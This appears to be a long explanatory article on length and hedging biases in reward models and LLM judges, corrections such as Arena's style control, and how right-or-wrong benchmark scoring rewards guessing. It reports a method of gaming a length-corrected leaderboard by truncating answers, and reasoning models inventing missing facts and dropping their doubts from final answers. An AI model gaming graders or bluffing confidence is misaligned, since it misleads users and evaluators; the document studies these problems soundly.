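P(the model's answer wins) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψγ)

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. The length difference between the two answers is d, and s is its standard deviation across instructions. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length, and the tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less. The last term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction (γ), which may affect the model and the baseline differently (ψ). To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

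Suppose θ = −0.4 and φ = 1.2, and difficulty has no effect. On half the instructions the model's answer is as long as the baseline's, and on the other half it is 200 tokens longer, so s = 100.

| | Equal length | 200 tokens longer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the length term | σ(−0.4) = 40% | σ(−0.4 + 1.2 × tanh 2) = 68% | 54% |
| Without the length term | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The model narrowly beats the baseline before the correction and clearly loses after it. But the figures would be the same if the extra 200 tokens contained accurate and useful detail. The regression uses only the fact that the longer answers won more often, so it also removes credit for any good content that came with the length.

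On the real benchmark, the correction narrowed the baseline model's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also changed the ranking. A version of Mistral fine-tuned by the company Snorkel had a higher raw win rate than Claude 3 Opus (34.9% against 29.0%), and its answers were nearly twice as long. After the correction, Claude led by 40.4% to 30.0%.

The correction also raised the ranking's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although a difference of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Arena's voters also favor longer answers and usually have no answer key, so closer agreement with them doesn't show that the corrected ranking rewards accuracy.

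The correction also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only those that compared well with the baseline. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers' short length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

### Style control on Arena

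LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a similar correction in August 2024 under the name "style control". Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe it as the usual Bradley–Terry regression with extra terms for style:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The β values are the models' scores, and the z values compare the two answers' length and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, z is the difference in tokens between the two answers divided by their total tokens. A 20-token difference therefore gives a z of 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. The regression estimates the γ values from all votes together, and the leaderboard then ranks models by β alone.

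With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. Length mattered far more than formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a later version that also controlled for emoji and emotional tone, reports a coefficient of 0.238 for length and at most 0.029 for any formatting feature. With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

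The site, now called Arena, still uses style control and publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard switched to the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking by default in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. This implies that style control was already the default for ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two other biases it had found in a new type of vote: a preference for the answer on the left, and an advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

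Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational. For example, a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and style control cannot separate the two effects.

### Newer reward models that mark down doubt and padding

Training requires a score for each answer, so it is not enough to correct the ranking afterwards. Fein and colleagues tested whether five current reward models still had the old biases. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, including the leader on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The others were a recent model from the research institute AllenAI and an older one from OpenAssistant, built on the DeBERTa language model.

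One test of hedging used questions from four test sets, with each answer written in two ways: "The answer is…" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". Reward models then chose between a correct and a wrong answer. Hedging only the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the OpenAssistant model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. The judge models in the EMBER benchmark had shown a similar weakness, but most of these reward models are newer.

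When both versions of an answer were wrong, the models usually preferred the plain version to the hedged one. The leading Skywork model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, chose the hedged version only 0.7% to 10% of the time, depending on the test set. The hedged version won more often in just one of the 20 combinations of model and test set. In that case, the AllenAI model chose it 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers.

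These models often ranked the correct answer first until the researchers hedged it. Marking down blanket hedges would be easier to justify if a judge had no other information about the answers. The leading Skywork model also penalized hedges about as often whether or not it could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it preferred the plain version of a correct answer 99.7% of the time when it could identify that answer without hedges, and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't.

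The length test, which used the padded mathematics solutions described earlier, showed overcorrection. Developers had trained the four newer models on data selected to remove the preference for long answers. All four chose the correct solution less often once it was padded, so a wrong solution could win by being shorter. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2%.

### Removing a bias from a reward model's activations

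Fein and colleagues then tried to remove these biases without retraining the models. Before a reward model gives an answer its score, it represents the answer internally as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged h over a set of hedged answers and subtracted the average for the same answers without hedges. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for hedging. They then changed the representation of every answer before the model scored it:

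h′ = h − α(p·h)p

The product p·h measures how far an answer's representation points in the hedging direction. With α = 1, the formula sets this component to zero for every answer, so the final score can no longer depend on it. For length, the researchers found p by comparing padded and concise correct solutions.

Removing the hedging direction cut the average penalty for a hedged correct answer from 22.6 points to about zero. The models' remaining response to hedges also made more sense. On MMLU, the leading Skywork model now scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged one 65.4% of the time when it could identify the correct answer, and 33.7% of the time when it couldn't.

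The table shows how often each model chose the correct mathematics solution over a wrong one, before and after the researchers removed the length direction.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Padded, before | Concise, after | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork (Qwen3 0.6B) | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork (Qwen3 8B) | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
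| AllenAI (Llama 3.1 8B) | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1 8B) | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

Three of the newer models recovered most of the accuracy they had lost to padding, but the remaining one barely improved. The OpenAssistant model had seemed competent only when the correct solution was longer, and without its length bias it did no better than chance.

On RewardBench 2, average accuracy stayed at 70.1% after the researchers removed the hedging direction and fell to 69.3% after they removed the length direction. They concluded that the corrections did no significant harm, but their test only ruled out a loss of five points or more, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

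Removing too much can also destroy useful information. In another test, the researchers labelled answers with low, medium or high confidence and measured how well each model's preferred label matched its ability to pick the correct answer. With α = 1, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Skywork model based on Qwen3, but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for the leading Skywork model. At half strength, the leading model's correlation did not change. With α = 1.5, the correlation was close to zero for all five models. Each model therefore needs its own strength, chosen using questions with known answers.

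The method worked poorly for sycophancy. Removing a single direction often made the models less willing to accept a user's suggestions, whether they were right or wrong.

### When training moves on to another cue

A correction that works on a test set can still fail in training. Lamparth and colleagues describe one such failure, reward bias substitution, in which developers suppress one surface cue and training shifts the model towards another. This can happen when the reward model still gives higher scores for the second cue and the two cues are correlated in the answers a model can give. Surface cues also tend to carry some real information about quality, so it is hard to remove their influence without losing some of that information.

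Hedging and length meet these conditions, because hedging adds words. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the leading Skywork model, which already gave hedges lower scores, and subtracted λ/100 points of reward per token. They did four training runs with each value of λ (0, 4 and 8).

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
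| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open trivia questions) | 56% | 41% |

At the strongest setting, the penalty deducted 0.08 points per token, so a six-token hedge lowered the score by about half a point, on top of whatever the reward model took off for the hedge itself. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed without the penalty, so the penalty probably caused the changes. Accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU did not change.

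The reason accuracy fell on TriviaQA is less clear. Shorter answers may have left the model less room to work towards the right one, which would explain the drop without any shift to confidence. The rise in stated confidence was also small, although confidence should have fallen given how much accuracy dropped. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so it shows that substitution can happen but not how common it is.

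Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no such check can reliably tell a successful correction from a harmful one, even if it includes the true quality of every answer in the set. In their proof, the reward model, correction and test answers stay the same, and only the model that developers start training from varies. The test scores are therefore identical, yet training leads to four different outcomes:

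| | Other surface cues stay the same | Another surface cue shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers get better | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| Answers get worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Training moves each model towards answers that the fixed set may not represent. To tell the outcomes apart, researchers need to measure both the quality of a model's answers after optimisation and the other cues in them. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different starting models, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported enough to confirm a successful correction.

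Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published method that estimates how reward rises with length across many questions and subtracts the trend. It cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But some questions need longer answers than others, and training and best-of-N selection compare answers to the same question. In that comparison on AlpacaEval prompts, all four newer reward models gave shorter answers higher rewards after the correction, and in three of them this effect was stronger than the original link with length. With one of the reward models, choosing the highest-scoring answer became 3.6 points less accurate on school mathematics. Fein and colleagues' method raised average accuracy on the same kind of test, but only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

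A fixed penalty per token that suits short answers is too high for long ones, because the link between length and reward weakens as answers get longer. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* instead trains a small network to predict the reward from length alone, then trains the reward model to fit raters' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. This improved accuracy on pairs where raters had chosen the shorter answer but lowered it on pairs where they had chosen the longer one, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

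### Truth that a style-neutral judge cannot see

A judge with no preference for length, layout or tone still can't reward the correct date for a treaty over a wrong one if it can't identify the correct date. The OpenAssistant model failed in this way on the mathematics problems.

Such a judge may still prefer a guess to an honest "I don't know". Without a bias against hedges, it should score "It was probably 1494" the same as "It was 1494", since both give the same date. But it can mark down an abstention because it gives no date, whatever its tone.

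Arena has therefore begun to check facts directly. Its factuality ranking, introduced in July 2026, takes a random sample of the answer pairs that users voted on and extracts the claims that can be checked on the web. AI search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true, and the answer with the higher average wins. Arena has checked more than 2 million claims this way and found only a weak positive correlation between models' factuality and their popularity with voters. Most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight. Some of this loss is expected, because models at the top of one ranking usually do less well on another that is only weakly related to it. The weak correlation is more informative, although it depends on the search agents' judgments and leaves out claims that they can't check online.

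Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes the ranking as an optional setting that weights factuality at 25% and users' votes at 75%. In the factuality part, an answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. A model that says "I don't know" therefore loses nothing on factuality, but it can still lose users' votes because uninformative answers do badly with users.

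## Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

A grader that ignores length and tone can still reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use this to explain why models still hallucinate after years of work on the problem. Most of the tests that developers use to compare models give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess, which has some chance of being right, scores better on average. Because developers choose and adjust their models to do well on these tests, they end up favouring models that guess.

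*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by a team mostly from OpenAI, illustrates this with two models. Model A admits when it is unsure and never hallucinates. Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever A would abstain. B gets everything right that A does, plus a few lucky guesses, so it ranks higher on accuracy.

### Why a guess beats an abstention

Kalai and colleagues state this formally as Observation 1, which covers a single question with a finite list of plausible replies, some of them abstentions. A binary grader gives every abstention 0 and every other reply either 0 or 1, with at least one reply getting 1. A probability distribution over possible graders represents the model's uncertainty about which replies earn the point. Under Observation 1, an abstention never has the highest expected score, whatever that distribution is.

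Under right-or-wrong marking, at least one reply has a higher expected score than abstaining. Every possible grader gives a point to at least one reply that is not an abstention, so these replies' chances of earning the point add up to at least 1. There are finitely many such replies, so at least one must have a positive chance, which gives it an expected score above zero, while every abstention scores exactly zero.

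Guessing raises a model's expected score however little it knows, but the gain can be tiny. A model that has no idea of 1,000 people's birthdays will guess about 3 correctly and 997 incorrectly. That adds 0.3 percentage points to its accuracy, and a developer who minded errors even slightly would give up that gain to avoid them. The incentive is much stronger when the model has partial knowledge. If it is 30% sure of each of 1,000 answers, it will guess about 300 correctly.

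Observation 1 also assumes that abstentions earn no points. Some tests include questions that nobody could answer from the information given and count "I don't know" as correct, so a model gains nothing by guessing on those questions.

### Why pretraining produces errors

Marking rules can explain why a model answers when it is unsure, but not where its plausible falsehoods come from. Kalai and colleagues trace these to pretraining, and prove that pretraining would lead to errors even if the training text contained none.

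They start from an easier task, which is to tell valid texts from errors. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. Half of the test items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors drawn at random from E. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every text, so it can serve as a classifier: a text counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. The theorem links the classifier's mistakes to the errors in the text the model generates:

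generated error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training data. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if the two totals differed, the model could predict the training text better by scaling those probabilities up or down.

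The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and both correspond to errors in generated text. If it accepts an error, the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there. If the classifier rejects a valid text, the model gives that text a probability of 1/|E| or less. In a calibrated model, such low-probability texts make up the same share of the output as of the training data. The valid texts among them have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E| in the output, so errors must make up the rest of that share.

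If someone's birthday never appears in the training data, a model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates gives each one 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier then rejects every date, including the right one, so it misclassifies half of the test. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × 50% − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches the share of wrong dates such a model would produce.

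To estimate how many facts are missing in this way, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It uses the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The model should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training data.

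The exact theorem is weaker when there are few training examples. It holds with 99% probability and subtracts several terms from the guaranteed error rate, the largest being (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of examples. For a calibrated model, a 20% share of one-off birthdays guarantees an error rate of about 18% with 100 million examples, but only about 8% with 1 million.

Models also make errors about facts that aren't rare. For example, they often invent references to books and articles, although texts tend to mention publications repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the models may represent such facts poorly. Their clearest example of a poor model is an old type that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "completely out of", it can't use the "She" or "He" that began the sentence, so it can't choose reliably between "her mind" and "his mind".

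Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would make no errors, and the theorem does not rule this out because the system would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Developers can move a model in that direction with training after pretraining, if they have a reason to.

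### What popular tests give for "I don't know"

To find out how common right-or-wrong marking is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in 2025.

| Benchmarks | How they mark an answer | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| IFEval | A program checks whether the answer follows instructions | None |
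| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | A model compares the answer with the key | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice, or a model compares the answer with the key | None |
| SWE-bench | The software patch has to pass tests | None |
| WildBench | A judge model gives a score from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Even WildBench may favour guessing. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem scores 3 or 4, and "I don't know" would fit that description. A fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations can score 5 or 6.

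Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, also reports how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. This doesn't remove the incentive to guess. A model could give a false answer to every question and still have perfect calibration if it stated 0% confidence each time.

Some influential tests have changed since that survey. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, bases 15% of its latest Intelligence Index on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. The test's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not answer correctly, so abstaining lowers it.

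That 5% is enough to discourage many guesses on AA-Omniscience. If a model gets half of the questions right, gets a quarter wrong and abstains on the rest, answering one more would raise its index score only if the answer were more than about 67% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis also uses a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam that lets models decline to answer. The claim that headline tests give no credit for abstaining is therefore less true than it was in 2025.

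### What abstaining costs in accuracy

The incentive is easiest to see in two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran each model twice, first with the questions alone and then with an added instruction to make its best guess because only correct answers earned credit.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
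| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini by accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower rank on the plain questions was not due to less knowledge.

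The two GPT-5-mini rows show that the instruction to guess made the model answer an extra 61.7% of the questions. Its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so about 9% of the extra answers were right. Abstaining had therefore lowered its accuracy by about 6 points and its error rate by about 56 points. Most users would probably accept that trade, but a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy doesn't count the avoided errors.

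OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper's earlier version, reports a narrower accuracy gap from a separate test of the same models. In that test, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and GPT-5-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. Kalai and colleagues also made newer models from four companies abstain whenever two of their own answers disagreed. These models made fewer errors, but they also lost accuracy.

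### When the judge misses errors

A benchmark with a reliable answer key rewards guessing because it gives no credit for abstaining. Raters and judge models miss errors, so they can reward guessing even if they give some credit for "I don't know".

An invented example shows how much missed errors can matter. Suppose a judge gives 1 point to any answer that seems right, deducts 1 point for an error it catches, and gives 0.3 points for an abstention. It catches each error with probability d. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

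p + (1 − p)[(1 − d) − d] = 1 − 2d(1 − p)

This is more than 0.3 when p is above 1 − 0.35/d.

| Chance of catching an error (d) | Answering pays if the model is | Average score of an answer that is certainly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | more than 65% sure | −1.0 |
| 70% | more than 50% sure | −0.4 |
| 50% | more than 30% sure | 0.0 |
| 35% | more than 0% sure | 0.3 |
| 20% | at any level of confidence | 0.6 |

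If a judge catches every error, abstaining scores higher on average than guessing whenever confidence is below 65%. If it catches only one error in five, guessing always scores higher on average under the same scoring rule, and even an answer that is certain to be wrong averages twice the score of an abstention. To bring the threshold back to 65%, the judge would have to deduct 9 points for each error it caught.

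The value of d can also depend on tone. In cautious answers, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported about 57% as many factual errors as the researchers did, but in authoritative answers they reported only about 9% as many. If these were the chances of catching an error, a cautiously worded guess would be worth making above 39% confidence, and an authoritative one would be worth making at any confidence level. The comparison is rough, because the crowdworkers and the researchers may have marked different answers as wrong. But it suggests how a preference for assertive wording could strengthen the incentive to guess.

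Nahar and colleagues found that participants were more satisfied with hallucinations than with abstentions, a pattern that resembles the bottom row of the table. Participants with a relatively high need for definite answers were also somewhat worse at noticing when an answer was false. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than hallucinations on a five-point scale, compared with 0.93 points among participants with a relatively low need.

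Rater preferences can also affect benchmarks with an answer key. Four of the ten benchmarks in the survey use a language model to grade at least some questions, and Kalai and colleagues note that such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics.

### Do test scores train models or only select them?

Kalai and colleagues describe how leaderboard scores influence models indirectly, when developers use them to choose data, architectures and training methods. A score does not itself change a model's parameters, and OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause" hallucinations. Other considerations can also outweigh the scores. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on SimpleQA.

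The link is more direct when developers use right-or-wrong marking as a training reward, as they often do for mathematics and programming. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) studied how such training affects abstention. The benchmark combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The team also adapted mathematics and science problems by deleting information needed to solve them.

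A judge model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The definition was broad, so a reply could count if it pointed out the missing information or expressed uncertainty. The main measure was the share of these questions on which a model abstained.

The team compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, including on the mathematics and science problems that such training targets. One of the reasoning models, s1.1, became more accurate on answerable questions. Letting it reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another.

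The reasoning models often made up the missing information, and they expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it isn't. This fits the idea that training rewards giving an answer even when the model has signs that none exists.

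Neither comparison isolates the effect of right-or-wrong rewards, because both reasoning models learned by imitating other models' written reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues found more direct evidence in Tülu 3, whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. Imitation training and then preference training (DPO) generally increased abstention, except on questions with missing context. The final stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded answers an automatic check marked correct, reduced abstention.

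Scoring abstentions as zero may not be the only cause. If every training problem has an answer, a model can learn to treat every problem as answerable, whatever the scoring rule. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the effect may have changed. But larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, which suggests that greater capability alone doesn't solve the problem. An instruction describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, which is consistent with part of the problem being their default behaviour rather than a lack of ability.

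### Falling error rates and better search

Hallucination has become less common even though most tests still reward guessing. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% on AA-Omniscience, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. This rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly. On SimpleQA, it works out at 97% for o4-mini and 25% for GPT-5-mini. The two tests have different questions, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the high rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, suggests that progress has not been steady.

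*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4.2%, among models with at least 45% accuracy. If a model with that rate answered half of the questions correctly, it would get about 2% of all questions wrong and abstain on about 48%.

These results show that accuracy tests don't force every successful model to guess. Developers can evidently choose to give up some accuracy for fewer errors, and Artificial Analysis notes that some models have reduced hallucination but lost accuracy. GPT-6 Astra avoided this trade-off by also answering more questions correctly. The tests still reward guessing, though, because a model with the same knowledge would score higher on accuracy if it guessed.

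Web search also weakens the incentive by leaving fewer questions that a model has to guess. OpenAI says that some models now reach nearly 100% on SimpleQA. But search can't find an unpublished birthday, or show which of two people with the same name the user means. A model will still gain from guessing on such questions if abstaining earns no marks.

Search does not remove every error on answerable questions either. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and checked their answers to 22 questions by hand. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes many of the answers as reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A model can make these mistakes while confident in its answer, so they aren't necessarily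 guesses.

### Errors that are not guesses

Some critics think the argument puts too much weight on incentives. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) offer a "structural rebuttal" to the view that hallucinations result mainly from badly designed evaluations and that better benchmarks and rewards could fix them. This objection applies less to Kalai and colleagues than that summary suggests, because they attribute the origin of many errors to pretraining and use the incentive to guess to explain why later training fails to remove them. Still, their proposed remedy depends on models being able to recognise when they are likely to be wrong.

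In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) show why this may be difficult. They gave models a description of a scientist that fitted two people, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked the models to choose. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% when the models saw only the two candidates' names. Many errors remained even when a model answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly, which means it had the knowledge it needed but did not use it.

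Models also make mistakes about everyday choices. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many recommend walking, even though the car has to be there. Hu and colleagues think the familiar link between short distances and walking overrides the purpose of the trip. On 500 such questions, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Credit for abstaining would prevent these errors only if the models had some sign that their answers might be wrong.

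## Scoring rules that make abstention worthwhile

A test can make "I don't know" worth saying by deducting points for errors. The larger the deduction, the more confident a model must be before answering is worth the risk.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

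p − L(1 − p)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is worthwhile when this is above 0, which means

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), so a tester who wants models to answer only when they are more than 75% confident must deduct 3 points for each error.

| Confidence threshold (t) | Error penalty (L) | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
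|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A tester can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p, so answering scores higher on average than abstaining when p > t. Each score on this scale is t plus (1 − t) times the score on the penalty scale, so for a given t the two scales rank models identically.

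Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward version because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of a point, guessing is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be right. The penalty version is easier to get wrong. Their 2025 preprint paired a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2 points, which actually gives a threshold of 67%, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* points out.

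In 1970 C. K. Chow showed that a threshold of this kind gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Exams often deduct points for errors too. With five options per question, a deduction of a quarter of a point makes a blind guess worth nothing on average, since L = 0.25 gives a threshold of 20%. A student who can rule out one option has a 25% chance of being right and should still guess, so a penalty of that size does little to discourage answers the student mostly doubts.

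On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made far more errors, so a penalty for errors can change which model ranks higher. The table applies three penalties to the two models' published rates and gives the scores in points per 100 questions.

| | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
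| A model that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At L = 1, GPT-5-mini leads o4-mini by more than 50 points. It scores higher at any penalty above about 0.08 points, so a tester who minds errors even slightly should prefer it. But at L = 1 both models score lower than a model that never answers. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it answered, and it needed 50% to match that model.

That comparison is a little unfair because neither model was told about a penalty. GPT-5-mini might have abstained instead of giving its weaker answers if it had been told.

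### Scoring stated probabilities

A tester could also ask for a probability along with each answer and score the probability. A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. The best-known example is the Brier score,

(q − y)²

where q is the stated probability of being right, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. If the true probability is p, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q = p. A model that is 70% sure expects a score of 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% and 0.30 if it states 100%. Both bluffing and false modesty cost something.

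Calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with the share that were right. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 answers right. The first states 60% confidence every time. The second states 90% on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% on the other 50, of which 15 are right. Both have a calibration error of zero, although only the second model's confidence helps readers tell good answers from bad ones. Their Brier scores differ, at 0.24 for the first and 0.15 for the second.

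A model that is always wrong can have perfect calibration by stating 0% confidence each time. Kalai and colleagues add that a model that is always right but states 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error, even though it never hallucinates. The Brier score has the same weakness when it covers only a model's confidence in its own answers, because a false answer given with 0% confidence gets a perfect score.

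The threshold rule offers a way to close this loophole. Suppose a grader submits the model's answer at every threshold below q and abstains on its behalf at every threshold above q. On the scale where abstaining earns t, the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

½ × [1 + y − (q − y)²]

This is the Brier score with its sign reversed, plus credit for being right. A correct answer with full confidence scores 1. A false answer with 0% confidence scores 0.5, the same as abstaining at every threshold, so the model gains nothing by giving it. Other proper scoring rules correspond to averages that give some thresholds more weight than others.

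A proper scoring rule checks a whole range of decisions, while a test that uses one threshold checks only one. However, a proper scoring rule requires the model to state its confidence as a number, which people rarely want in a conversation, and someone still has to decide whether to show them an answer with a stated confidence of 30%.

### Telling the model how it will be scored

The harm an error does depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym is usually less harmful than inventing the weight limit of a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. A test question without a stated penalty for errors therefore gives a model no way to determine whether the tester would deduct nothing or nine points for a wrong answer.

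Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. For t = 0.75, testers tell the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75% and explain that an abstention counts as 75% correct. For t = 0, they tell it never to abstain. Testers can add these instructions to existing benchmarks, so developers don't need a separate hallucination test that few people look at.

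A case study tested whether this changes developers' incentives, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It used the consistency check from the previous section, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges that its answers disagree. Each cell below gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

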